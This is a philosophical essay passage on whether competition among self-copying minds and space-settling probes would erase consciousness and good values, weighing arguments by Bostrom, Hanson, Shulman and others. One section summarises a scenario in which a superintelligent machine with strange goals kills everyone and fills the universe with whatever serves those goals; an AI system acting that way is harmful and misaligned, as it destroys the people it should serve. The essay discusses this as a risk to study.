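Bostrom hopes that future minds would keep music and jokes as a way to show off. This would work only if these displays were hard to produce. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a sick bird can't easily grow a fine one, and jokes and music likewise take wit, practice and spare time. Conscious play could then survive because the advantage of showing off would make up for the effort.

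He gives three reasons to doubt this. Many showy displays in nature exist to attract mates, but advanced minds might reproduce by copying themselves and so need no mates. They might also be able to prove their qualities with less effort, such as by letting others read their code. Even now, a bank considering a loan looks at statements and ownership documents, which are better evidence of wealth than an expensive watch.

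Bostrom's last reason is that many costly displays aren't worth having. In some potlatch ceremonies on the Pacific coast of North America, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own property to gain status. Future minds could keep displays like that and lose valuable ones such as music.

A display could also survive without any experience behind it, unless the display revealed consciousness itself. Bidner and Francois propose that consciousness evolved because it solved a social problem. It might do so if people choose partners partly by how they describe their inner lives. Someone with a rich inner life only has to report it, while an impostor has to learn what such a life is like. Richer inner lives are harder to fake, so a good description is evidence that the speaker has one.

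This could help explain why people are conscious, but it gives little reason to expect that later replicators would be. Replicators that could inspect each other's code wouldn't need to hear about each other's feelings. A program that had learned from billions of human descriptions of feelings could also produce a convincing one very easily, so its description would be poor evidence that it felt anything.

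### Conscious life inside an unconscious economy

Alexander has suggested, almost as science fiction, that consciousness might return even after competition had removed it from Bostrom's society. He begins with an economy so competitive that an agent must always take the most profitable action or die. The agents' behaviour would then be about as predictable as chemistry, and an outsider might think a region full of them had its own laws of physics.

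Simple laws can produce complicated patterns. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. Some patterns travel across the grid, and people have designed others that copy themselves. Alexander imagines that patterns in the economy might begin to copy themselves too, without any agent noticing that it was part of one. If the copies varied and some spread better than others, the patterns could evolve. Eventually they might become conscious and study the agents as we study atoms. They might then build an economy of their own and fall into the same trap.

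Such beings would be large. A human body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If a being needed that many agents, each as small as the 70-million-atom machine Freitas described, it would contain about 5 × 10^35 atoms and, if these were mostly carbon, weigh about 10 million tonnes. A galaxy has room for many beings of that size. Time may be a bigger problem, because Alexander expects each level to run more slowly than the one below it. Evolution took around four billion years to get from microbes to people, and slower patterns might need longer than the stars will last.

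The agents might also break up the patterns. If a pattern used resources that an agent could have kept, agents that broke it up would do better, so only patterns that were harmless or helpful to the agents would be safe. Even if the patterns evolved minds, those minds would be conscious only if a network of trades can have experiences, which a functionalist might accept and Pearce presumably wouldn't. Their lives might not be good, either, since natural selection would have shaped them much as it shaped animals. Still, the idea is a reason not to assume that an unconscious universe must stay unconscious.

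### A superintelligence with no use for feeling

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect little consciousness for somewhat different reasons. They warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone, and in the book's online companion they consider what the machine would do with the universe afterwards. In their scenario, a single machine with strange goals could fill the reachable universe with whatever served those goals, without any competition between replicators.

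*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of that companion, argues that thinking and the feeling of thinking are separate. A body with no brain could in principle make all the motions of a sneeze if someone sent the right signals to its nerves, but it wouldn't feel the sneeze. Similarly, a calculator does arithmetic without a mathematician's experience of it. The companion also describes AIXI, a one-line mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker. AIXI could solve a very wide range of problems, but nothing in its definition looks like a feeling.

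These examples show that some problem-solving doesn't need consciousness, but they are weaker evidence about what is efficient. AIXI needs infinite computing power, as the companion acknowledges, so it doesn't have to be efficient. Deep Blue examined around 200 million chess positions a second to compete with a man who could consider only a few. Perhaps feelings help brains find good answers with less searching, and a replicator short of energy would benefit from the same help.

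Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is usually more than one way to do a job. Fireflies make light with their own chemicals, deep-sea anglerfish with glowing bacteria, and engineers with bulbs. Consciousness may do something important in humans, but other minds could do the same job without it. *Losing the Future* adds that researchers who learn more about a mental ability nearly always find new ways to produce it. Researchers built artificial intelligence without copying a brain neuron by neuron, which some enthusiasts in the 2000s had insisted was the only realistic route.

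Yudkowsky and Soares think that whether consciousness exists in the distant future depends mostly on whether something wants it to. A machine that began without consciousness would probably have no reason to add it. Even a conscious machine might remove its own consciousness, because being conscious doesn't entail valuing consciousness. If the machine has rivals, wanting consciousness to exist may not be enough, since consciousness is one of the values that Carlsmith fears may be uncompetitive.

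Consciousness might also survive but be rare. Suppose the deepest kind of reflection is always conscious when done efficiently. A machine whose goal was to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible still wouldn't need to use most of its matter for deep reflection. Replicators could likewise have a few conscious planners directing a galaxy of unconscious factories.

*Losing the Future* puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. The paper calls this a guess and gives reasons why it might be wrong. Companies train current AI systems to predict what people say, so the systems may copy some of the mechanisms behind human feelings. A machine might also model a person in so much detail that the model would be briefly conscious.

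### Successors that only seem conscious

People could also hand over the universe willingly because they wrongly believed their successors were conscious. Suppose uploading offered a life without illness, and uploaded friends reported being happier than ever. More people would upload each year, until only digital minds were left to settle space. If none of them had experiences, an unconscious society would have replaced humanity without anyone resisting.

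Asking the uploads wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a discussion with Forethought, Carlsmith considered a patient whose surgeons replace her brain with a computer that does the same things. She wakes up and says that it feels just the same, and he finds it most natural to believe her. But if consciousness depends on physical make-up, the computer might say those words without being conscious. An exact functional copy would give the same answer either way, so its answer is no evidence of whether it is conscious. Someone who was 70 per cent confident that uploads were conscious before hearing from them should still be 70 per cent confident after a million such reports.

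The mistake could do harm long before everyone uploaded. *AI sentience and welfare misalignment risk* notes that debates about conscious machines now focus mostly on preventing their suffering, but could shift towards maximizing their welfare. A commenter on *Not understanding sentience is a significant x-risk* imagines artificial agents neglecting people and animals to improve the supposed wellbeing of AIs, with help from very moral people. Someone who replied doubts that one group's wellbeing would have to come at the other's expense. This doubt seems right while resources are plentiful, but not once the groups need the same energy.

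The opposite mistake would be to treat suffering machines as mere tools. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* says that conscious AIs would deserve rights and good treatment, and suggests that for now companies should make their systems as unlikely to be conscious as possible. Carlsmith expects that biological brains will eventually do only a tiny fraction of an advanced civilisation's computing. If he is right, either mistake could affect nearly all future minds, or apparent minds.

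### How the ranking changes

If value requires experience, a universe of replicators is worth zero only if they feel nothing. Suppose the conscious future has an expected value of 40, allowing for the chance that it turns out badly. Replicators use more of the available resources, so their universe would be worth 100 if they were blissful and −100 if they were miserable. These values and the probabilities in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

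| What the replicators feel | Illustrative value | Illustrative probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Bliss | +100 | 15% | +15 |
| Misery | −100 | 5% | −5 |
| **Expected value if nobody knows** | | | **+10** |

Replicators known to be blissful would be better than the conscious future, with a value of 100 compared to 40. Replicators known to feel nothing would be worse than the conscious future, and miserable ones would be worse than an empty universe. If nobody knows what the replicators feel, their expected value is 10, which is better than an empty universe but worse than the conscious future.

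If *b* is the probability of bliss and *m* the probability of misery, the expected value of the replicator future is 100(*b* − *m*). This exceeds the conscious future's 40 only when bliss is more than 40 percentage points more likely than misery. So someone could think replicators would almost certainly be conscious and still prefer the conscious future, if they thought misery was about as likely as bliss. Weighting suffering ten times as heavily would change the value of misery from −100 to −1,000 and the expected value to 15 − 50, or −35. It would also lower the conscious future's 40, since that figure includes some risk of suffering.

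Some people would reject valuing bliss at 100. *Losing the Future* imagines galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much pleasure as it can, forever. It calls this a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. A hedonist would have to disagree if the small brains contained more pleasure. Someone who valued bliss without friendship or variety at less than 40 would prefer the conscious future even if the replicators were certainly blissful. The bliss also might not last, because pure replicators would abandon it as soon as they found something more efficient.

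With the table's figures, a civilisation would benefit from learning what the replicators felt before deciding whether to let them take over. If it knew, it could choose the replicators in the 15 per cent of cases where they were blissful and keep its own future in the other 85 per cent. The expected value would be 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 40, or 49, compared with 40 for keeping its own future without finding out. A gain of 9 would justify a very long wait, since waiting loses so little of the reachable universe. But the knowledge would have to come from a well-tested theory of consciousness, because the replicators' own reports might be the same whatever they felt.

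## How a valuable future could persist among replicators

Competition could favour replicators, but their share of the universe would depend on how much good values slow down the people who hold them and on whether the competition ever ends. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that good values might cause almost no slowdown in a race to settle space.

He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time, with no one else in reach. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Any welfare they produce is slight or negative, and if they felt nothing, they would be unconscious replicators.

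Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can avoid losing to the Locusts by putting happiness off, since a star used for happiness can't be used to build new probes. They send out probes at nearly top speed, and the probes copy themselves at each stop, just as Locust probes do. Once they have reached the most distant reachable galaxies, they start using their resources to make good lives. Until then the two civilisations might look much the same from outside, and the Eudaimonian probes might feel nothing either.

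Shulman thinks that if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and wasted none of it, the result could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians.

### The cost of carrying a goal

A Eudaimonian probe differs from a Locust probe only in carrying an extra instruction. Both need a program clever enough to run the expedition, star maps, and a technical library, which Shulman guesses might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction to turn to welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to that. Data storage is also a small part of a probe compared with its engines, fuel and factory equipment, so the instruction might slow the journey by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

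10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01 light-years.

That is about 20 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune, and the nearest star is more than 400 times farther away than that. Uneven gaps between stars or a few unlucky collisions would matter more.

The figure is based on guesses about machines nobody has designed. If good values slowed the Eudaimonians by 1 per cent, perhaps because they insisted on sending living passengers, they would fall behind by 10^10 × 10^−2, or 100 million, light-years, which is 40 times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

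Whether a given penalty is fatal depends on how much of a lead the slower side has. Suppose the Eudaimonians start *d* light-years from the Locusts, and both sides race for the stars that lie directly behind the Eudaimonians. If the speed penalty is a fraction *ε*, the Locusts catch up after roughly *d*/*ε* light-years. With a lead of 10 light-years and a penalty of 1 per cent, they catch up after about 1,000 light-years, well inside the Milky Way. With a penalty of one part in a trillion they would need 10 trillion light-years, about 600 times farther than any probe can ever get. The largest harmless penalty is about one part in 1.6 billion. (This ignores the expansion of space during the trip, and assumes that Locust probes can fly past Eudaimonian stars without anyone stopping them.)

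Shulman's result depends on the reachable universe being finite. If there were always more unclaimed stars ahead, even a tiny penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond. Cosmic expansion prevents this by putting distant galaxies out of reach. His argument also requires that the probes keep their goal for billions of years and that the settlements remain defensible until the good lives can begin and long afterwards.

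### Keeping a goal unchanged

Shulman expects meaningful mutations in probes to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things, because computers can compare several copies of the same data and repair the differences.

A probe can keep its instructions nearly free of errors by storing redundant copies. Suppose it stores three copies, compares them once a year, and changes any bit that disagrees with the other two. If each copy of a bit has an independent one in a million chance of flipping between checks, the repair goes wrong only when at least two of the three flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or three in a trillion. With 15 copies, at least eight would have to flip together, and the probability falls to about 6 × 10^−45. Even if 10^22 settlements, roughly one for each star in 20 billion large galaxies, each kept 15 copies of instructions a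 billion bits long and checked them every year for 10 billion years, the chance of a single bit going wrong anywhere would be less than one in a thousand.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a burst of radiation could damage all 15 at once, and a flaw in the checking program could be present in every probe from the start. The scheme protects the wording of a goal but not its interpretation. A probe could perfectly preserve an instruction to create happy people and then apply it to something that was neither happy nor a person. The scheme also doesn't stop anyone with access to the probe from deliberately rewriting every copy. Locusts can use the same scheme to keep their own goals from changing.

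A commenter on Shulman's argument worried that mutants inside the frontier might drop the instruction and do better without it. By Shulman's figures, a mutant that lost only the instruction would be one part in a trillion faster, which is far too little to let it take over during the race. It would be more dangerous afterwards, when its neighbours began using their stars to support good lives. The mutant would go on building probes, and it could get more stars only by taking them from its neighbours.

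### Burning the cosmic commons

Fourteen years earlier, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) had modelled a similar race and described a much bleaker frontier. In his model, colonists send *seeds* to *oases* such as stars. A seed that arrives safely grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonists also differ in their preferences, and the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the leading edge.

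Let *R* be the resources a colony can spend on seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the leading edge is then

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*).

If *G* is greater than 1, some colonists can trade part of the surplus for speed and pull ahead of the others, and this continues until no surplus remains. The leading edge therefore moves at the highest speed that keeps *G* at 1, and on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, however rich the oasis was. A colony that could make a million seeds would send them so fast or so far that, on average, all but one were lost.

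Tough seeds are a large advantage in such a race. If the danger per light-year is constant, doubling the distance a seed typically survives reduces the number of seeds a colony has to launch to its square root. A colony that would have to launch a trillion ordinary seeds could instead launch a million that typically survive twice as far, or a thousand that survive four times as far.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal and slow-burning trunks behind. Colonists who fell behind but kept the preferences of those at the frontier would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. This threatens a valuable future because the frontier selects for people who care about little else, and because the race uses up resources even when everyone in it means well.

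The second problem applies fully to the Eudaimonians, since their plan is to race like Locusts. Hanson's paper doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would use up, and a small change of assumptions makes an enormous difference. Suppose two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount *c* from its own half, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spent. If its rival spends *c*′, it ends up with

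(0.5 − *c*) + *c*/(*c* + *c*′).

When both spend 0.25, neither can do better by changing its spending. Together they use up half of what they started with, or a quarter of the two galaxies, and then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if both had spent the same tiny amount. If extra spending has very little effect, so that the shares depend on *c* raised to the power 0.01, each spends only 0.0025, or 0.5% of what it owned.

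Physics gives some reason to expect that putting more energy into speed would gain little. Accelerating a probe from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light takes more than three times the energy and makes it less than 0.1 per cent faster. That could still decide a close race, since over 10 billion light-years the faster probe would arrive about nine million years earlier. Civilisations might also use up their stars to build warships or larger numbers of probes. It's quite possible that the race would waste a negligible amount, or that it would waste most of what matters.

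Shulman adds that burning resources becomes less useful as the universe fills up, because fewer unclaimed galaxies remain. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached and could cut back well before then.

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman's argument. He said that a civilisation that held a large part of the frontier at the start could hold a large part of whatever was left unburned at the end, provided it competed as hard as anyone and used a star for itself only once that star was too far behind the frontier to help it compete. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right, but a civilisation would still have to decide to program its probes that way, and it could plausibly prefer to use its nearest thousand stars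 for itself immediately.

The number of stops also matters, since selection works over generations. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one trip. A journey of 10 billion light-years would then take at least 10,000 generations, enough for small differences to add up. If a probe could fly directly to its final galaxy and send copies to the stars there, it would need only two generations, too few for selection to have much effect.

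### Holding what one has settled

The strategy of expanding first fails if someone else can later take the stars. Another of Shulman's commenters thought settlers might have to devote all their resources to attack and defence just to survive. Hanson's later essay gives a reason to hope otherwise. Travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up far more than the oasis was worth, so the first settlers could hold it indefinitely.

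Hanson also thinks a few colonists would stay behind as the frontier moved on. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against this, because leaving a tiny fraction of resources at an oasis hardly slows the rest. Those few could fill the empty oases around them and turn a dead region into a lively one. Their way of life would depend on whatever their ancestors at the frontier happened to pass on, so good values might survive there without having outcompeted others. He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

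Defence may not be so easy. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy an oasis using few resources, even if they couldn't capture it. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A weapon that only destroys can't gain territory, but it can be used to make threats, which puts the Eudaimonians at a disadvantage. They care about the people who would die, while Locusts that feel nothing and value only expansion would lose only territory. The side that minds destruction less can demand more, and the Eudaimonians can't gain that advantage without giving up the values that define them.

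If long-term security were impossible, Shulman thinks a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly. A patient civilisation might prefer to draw on a star's energy over trillions of years, because computers can do more with the same energy as the universe cools. One that expected an attack could run its computers at once and accept fewer good lives.

### Suffering along the way

If the probes were conscious, their own experiences would also affect how good the future was. A commenter asked Shulman to imagine that every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving to death. Nearly every seed fails at the leading edge of colonization in Hanson's model, so life there would then be horrible, even if happiness were the final goal.

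Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, and that the heavy machinery at each stop would have little room for it either. The arithmetic seems to support him, if the race ends as planned. If a million probes fail for each one that succeeds, and each failed probe has a mind as large as a human's, then after 10,000 generations 10 billion minds will have suffered for every line of probes that reaches its final star. Bostrom estimated that computers around one star could run 10^25 human minds, which is 10^15 times as many.

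This won't comfort someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for agony. It also counts future good lives that may never exist, for example because the instruction was badly written or a neighbour attacked first. The suffering would be fairly certain and would come long before the happiness.

The commenter also asked why anyone would pay for happiness in a distant galaxy when nobody gets any personal benefit from it. Shulman replied that launching the first seeds would take an enormous common effort, and that it's hard to rally people around creating Locusts. Probes with a payload could offer their builders defence, scientific information, and, from nearby stars, even materials. The commenter also pointed out that rich and varied lives may be harder to specify than simple bliss, less efficient to run, and open to a new round of natural selection once people are living them. By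 the end of the exchange he thought he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic, though he had still received little answer to that last point, which is where Bostrom's argument begins.

### Bostrom's two remedies

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how a society could keep eudaemonic agents from losing to fitter rivals that aren't eudaemonic. It could prevent the rivals from arising or change the conditions that make them fitter.

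Preventing dangerous variants takes more than accurate copying, because people can also change themselves or their machines on purpose. A society that relied on prevention would have to watch every place where someone could build such a variant, for as long as that remained possible.

The other remedy is to let the rivals exist but remove their advantage, which taxes and subsidies could do. Suppose eudaemonic agents increase their resources by 1 per cent per generation, because they spend time on music and friends, while their rivals manage 2 per cent. If the government takes 1 per cent of the rivals' resources at the end of each generation, the rivals end up with 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098, times what they started with. The eudaemonic agents have 1.01 times as much as they started with, so they are now slightly fitter. Giving them the tax revenue would increase their lead.

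Bostrom argues that only a singleton could make such a policy last. A tax changes what is fit only where someone collects it. If one region taxes the drudges and another doesn't, the drudges in the second region keep growing at 2 per cent, and eventually they are rich enough to move into the first or dictate terms to it. Every government that foresaw this would be tempted to drop its tax. The singleton therefore has to cover all serious competitors, including any aliens within reach.

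Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a supremely powerful machine, or even a widely shared moral code if it could enforce itself, so a singleton doesn't require a dictator. It could also contain many different independent groups and let them compete over anything that didn't threaten the whole.

To apply the tax to agents that lack consciousness, the government must know which ones those are, and a machine's own report may be worthless as evidence. Limiting how fast *any* agent can copy itself might work better. Such a limit requires no theory of consciousness, and it removes much of the reward for giving up everything that doesn't help with copying. But it would also restrict people who wanted large families for excellent reasons.

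### Why Shulman and Bostrom disagree

Shulman thinks good values could keep a large share of the universe without controlling all of it. Bostrom thinks they need something that controls everyone. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions.

| Question | Shulman's race | Bostrom's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| What do good values cost? | The storage for one instruction | Time and energy, in every generation |
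| When does competition end? | When every reachable galaxy has an owner | Never, unless somebody stops it |
| Do goals change? | Hardly at all, thanks to error correction | Yes, because agents alter themselves to compete |
| Who competes? | Two civilisations, each united behind one plan | Many agents in one economy |
| Can the slower side keep what it has? | Yes, because invasion costs too much | Perhaps not, once its rivals are far richer |

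The first row seems the most important. Storing a goal takes almost no resources, while living by it takes a lot. Shulman's Eudaimonians only store their goal while the race lasts, and start living by it when they can no longer lose anything by doing so. Bostrom's agents never reach that point, so they have to support themselves while devoting resources to enjoyment, in competition with rivals that devote none.

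Bostrom and Shulman could therefore both be right about different stages. Shulman describes a contest between civilisations that have already settled what they want. He doesn't explain how the Eudaimonians came to agree on a plan lasting billions of years, or what keeps their happy descendants from evolving into something else after the race is over. For that they would need a local version of the singleton Bostrom recommends, with enough authority to hold their own territory to the plan, but they wouldn't need authority over the Locusts. If Shulman is right about speed and defence, a valuable future could last beside a worthless one, and the claim that only a singleton could preserve it is too strong.

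A rough calculation can compare a singleton with a universe split evenly between Eudaimonians and Locusts. Suppose a universe run entirely on good values is worth 1, and a singleton would have good values with probability *q* and otherwise produce nothing of value. The singleton's expected value is then *q*, while an even split with no waste is worth 0.5, so the singleton is better only if *q* is above 50 per cent. If the race wastes a quarter of all resources, the Eudaimonians keep 0.375, and the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. If the Locusts would take nearly everything, the singleton is better at almost any *q*. But if a bad singleton would be worth −1 rather than 0, the expected value is *q* − (1 − *q*), and *q* must be above 75 per cent for the singleton to beat an even split with no waste.

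### Making well-being competitive

A third approach is to look for ways of being happy that also help people compete. Gómez-Emilsson wants to delay a singleton for as long as possible, but also to avoid what he calls Moloch, a complete lack of control in which cooperation fails. He proposes changing our brains so that we feel good all the time and remain useful to other people.

Permanently happy people might stop doing anything. Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast (excitement and drive), slow (deep relaxation) and spiritual (a sense that the world as a whole is good). He thinks someone who could switch on only one of them would tend to get stuck there, as people do with stimulants and opioids. He suggests linking them in a cycle, so that each kind gradually wears off and makes the next one easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work with great zest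 in the morning, spend the afternoon in strange and creative states of mind, and relax blissfully at night. Although they are never unhappy, they don't want to stay in any one state for long.

Happy beings would need more than good moods to earn a living. Gómez-Emilsson lists seven traits they should have, including an accurate picture of their surroundings, the ability to get out of mental loops, and the ability to produce information about consciousness that others want. People already pay a great deal for films, music and holidays. He imagines that they would also pay explorers who found new and better experiences and could explain how to have them, so happiness would be part of the explorers' work. Since everyone could use each discovery, people would gain by helping one another succeed.

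He tests the idea against three conditions that a strategy must meet to dominate for a long time. It has to do well against other strong strategies, do well against itself, and resist opponents designed to exploit it. Unconditional cooperation shows why the third condition matters. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each when they meet, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In a population with 1 per cent cheats, cooperators average 2.97 points and cheats 4.96. The cheats multiply until they mostly meet each other, and the average score falls to about 1.

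His explorers should do well against themselves, because they share what they find. They might resist exploitation if they admitted only benevolent members and understood minds better than would-be manipulators did. He recognises that his case is weakest on the condition about other strong strategies. The explorers prosper only if others around them want to buy good experiences, and pure replicators have no use for such experiences.

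In 2017 Gómez-Emilsson thought there was still time, because much of the economy sold pleasant experiences, many people were altruistic, and happy people tended to be more productive. He also quotes Pearce's hope that parents who can choose their children's genes will choose cheerful ones, so that selection would make each generation happier. All of this depends on what customers and parents want, and selection acts on those wants too. A customer who spends a tenth of his income on bliss has less left for copying himself than a neighbour with the same income who spends nothing on it.

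For this reason Gómez-Emilsson suggests finding environments that inherently reward altruism, where similar environments without the reward either couldn't exist or would collapse before pure replicators could evolve in them. He doesn't identify one, but if one existed, it would be the best solution because nobody would have to enforce it. Without one, his proposal looks more like a way to keep good lives viable for some time. He seems to partly accept this, because he hopes his explorers could eventually bring about a good singleton, which is close to Bostrom's answer.

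### The price of making it last

Every method of making good values last could also preserve bad ones. Keeping fifteen copies of an instruction also preserves any mistake in the original. If settlers had taken slavery into space, error correction would have kept it normal in every galaxy they reached, and we may have blind spots of our own. One of Shulman's commenters thought it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know what they wanted far better than we do.

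Fixed goals would make any mistake in them permanent, but Shulman's design leaves room for correction. A probe could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after it, so that people could launch first and decide later how to use the settled galaxies. The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that a million years of reflection after the launch would put only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies beyond the reach of new orders. But whoever controlled the transmitter would control the probes, which would create a strong incentive to steal it, and a Locust who did so would win the whole race at once.

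A singleton concentrates power still further. An authority able to find and stop a dangerous replicator anywhere could do the same to a dissident, and no rival state could shelter the dissident or show that another way of life worked. Elections and divided powers would help, but a world government that lost them would be much harder to repair than a country that did, because, unlike every past tyranny, it would leave no one outside its rule.

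Such a society might also become static. A government that fears a single escaped variant has a motive to forbid anything unfamiliar, including new kinds of mind whose lives would be better than ours. It could instead limit copying, or set a tax that only cancels the advantage of drudgery, and leave art, science, family life and most politics free to change. Narrower rules prevent fewer good changes, but a clever replicator can get around them more easily.

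In his later essay, Hanson argues that a central power can control colonists only while growth near the Earth is still rapid, because richer and better-equipped expeditions can then overtake anyone who leaves early. Once growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer reach the frontier in time to matter. People who want common rules for everyone therefore have to agree on them before the expansion starts, when they know least about what the rules should say. Waiting would give them time to learn and would only slightly reduce how much of the universe they could reach. But waiting works only if nobody launches in the meantime, and preventing launches already requires much of the central power that people were supposed to use the delay to think about.
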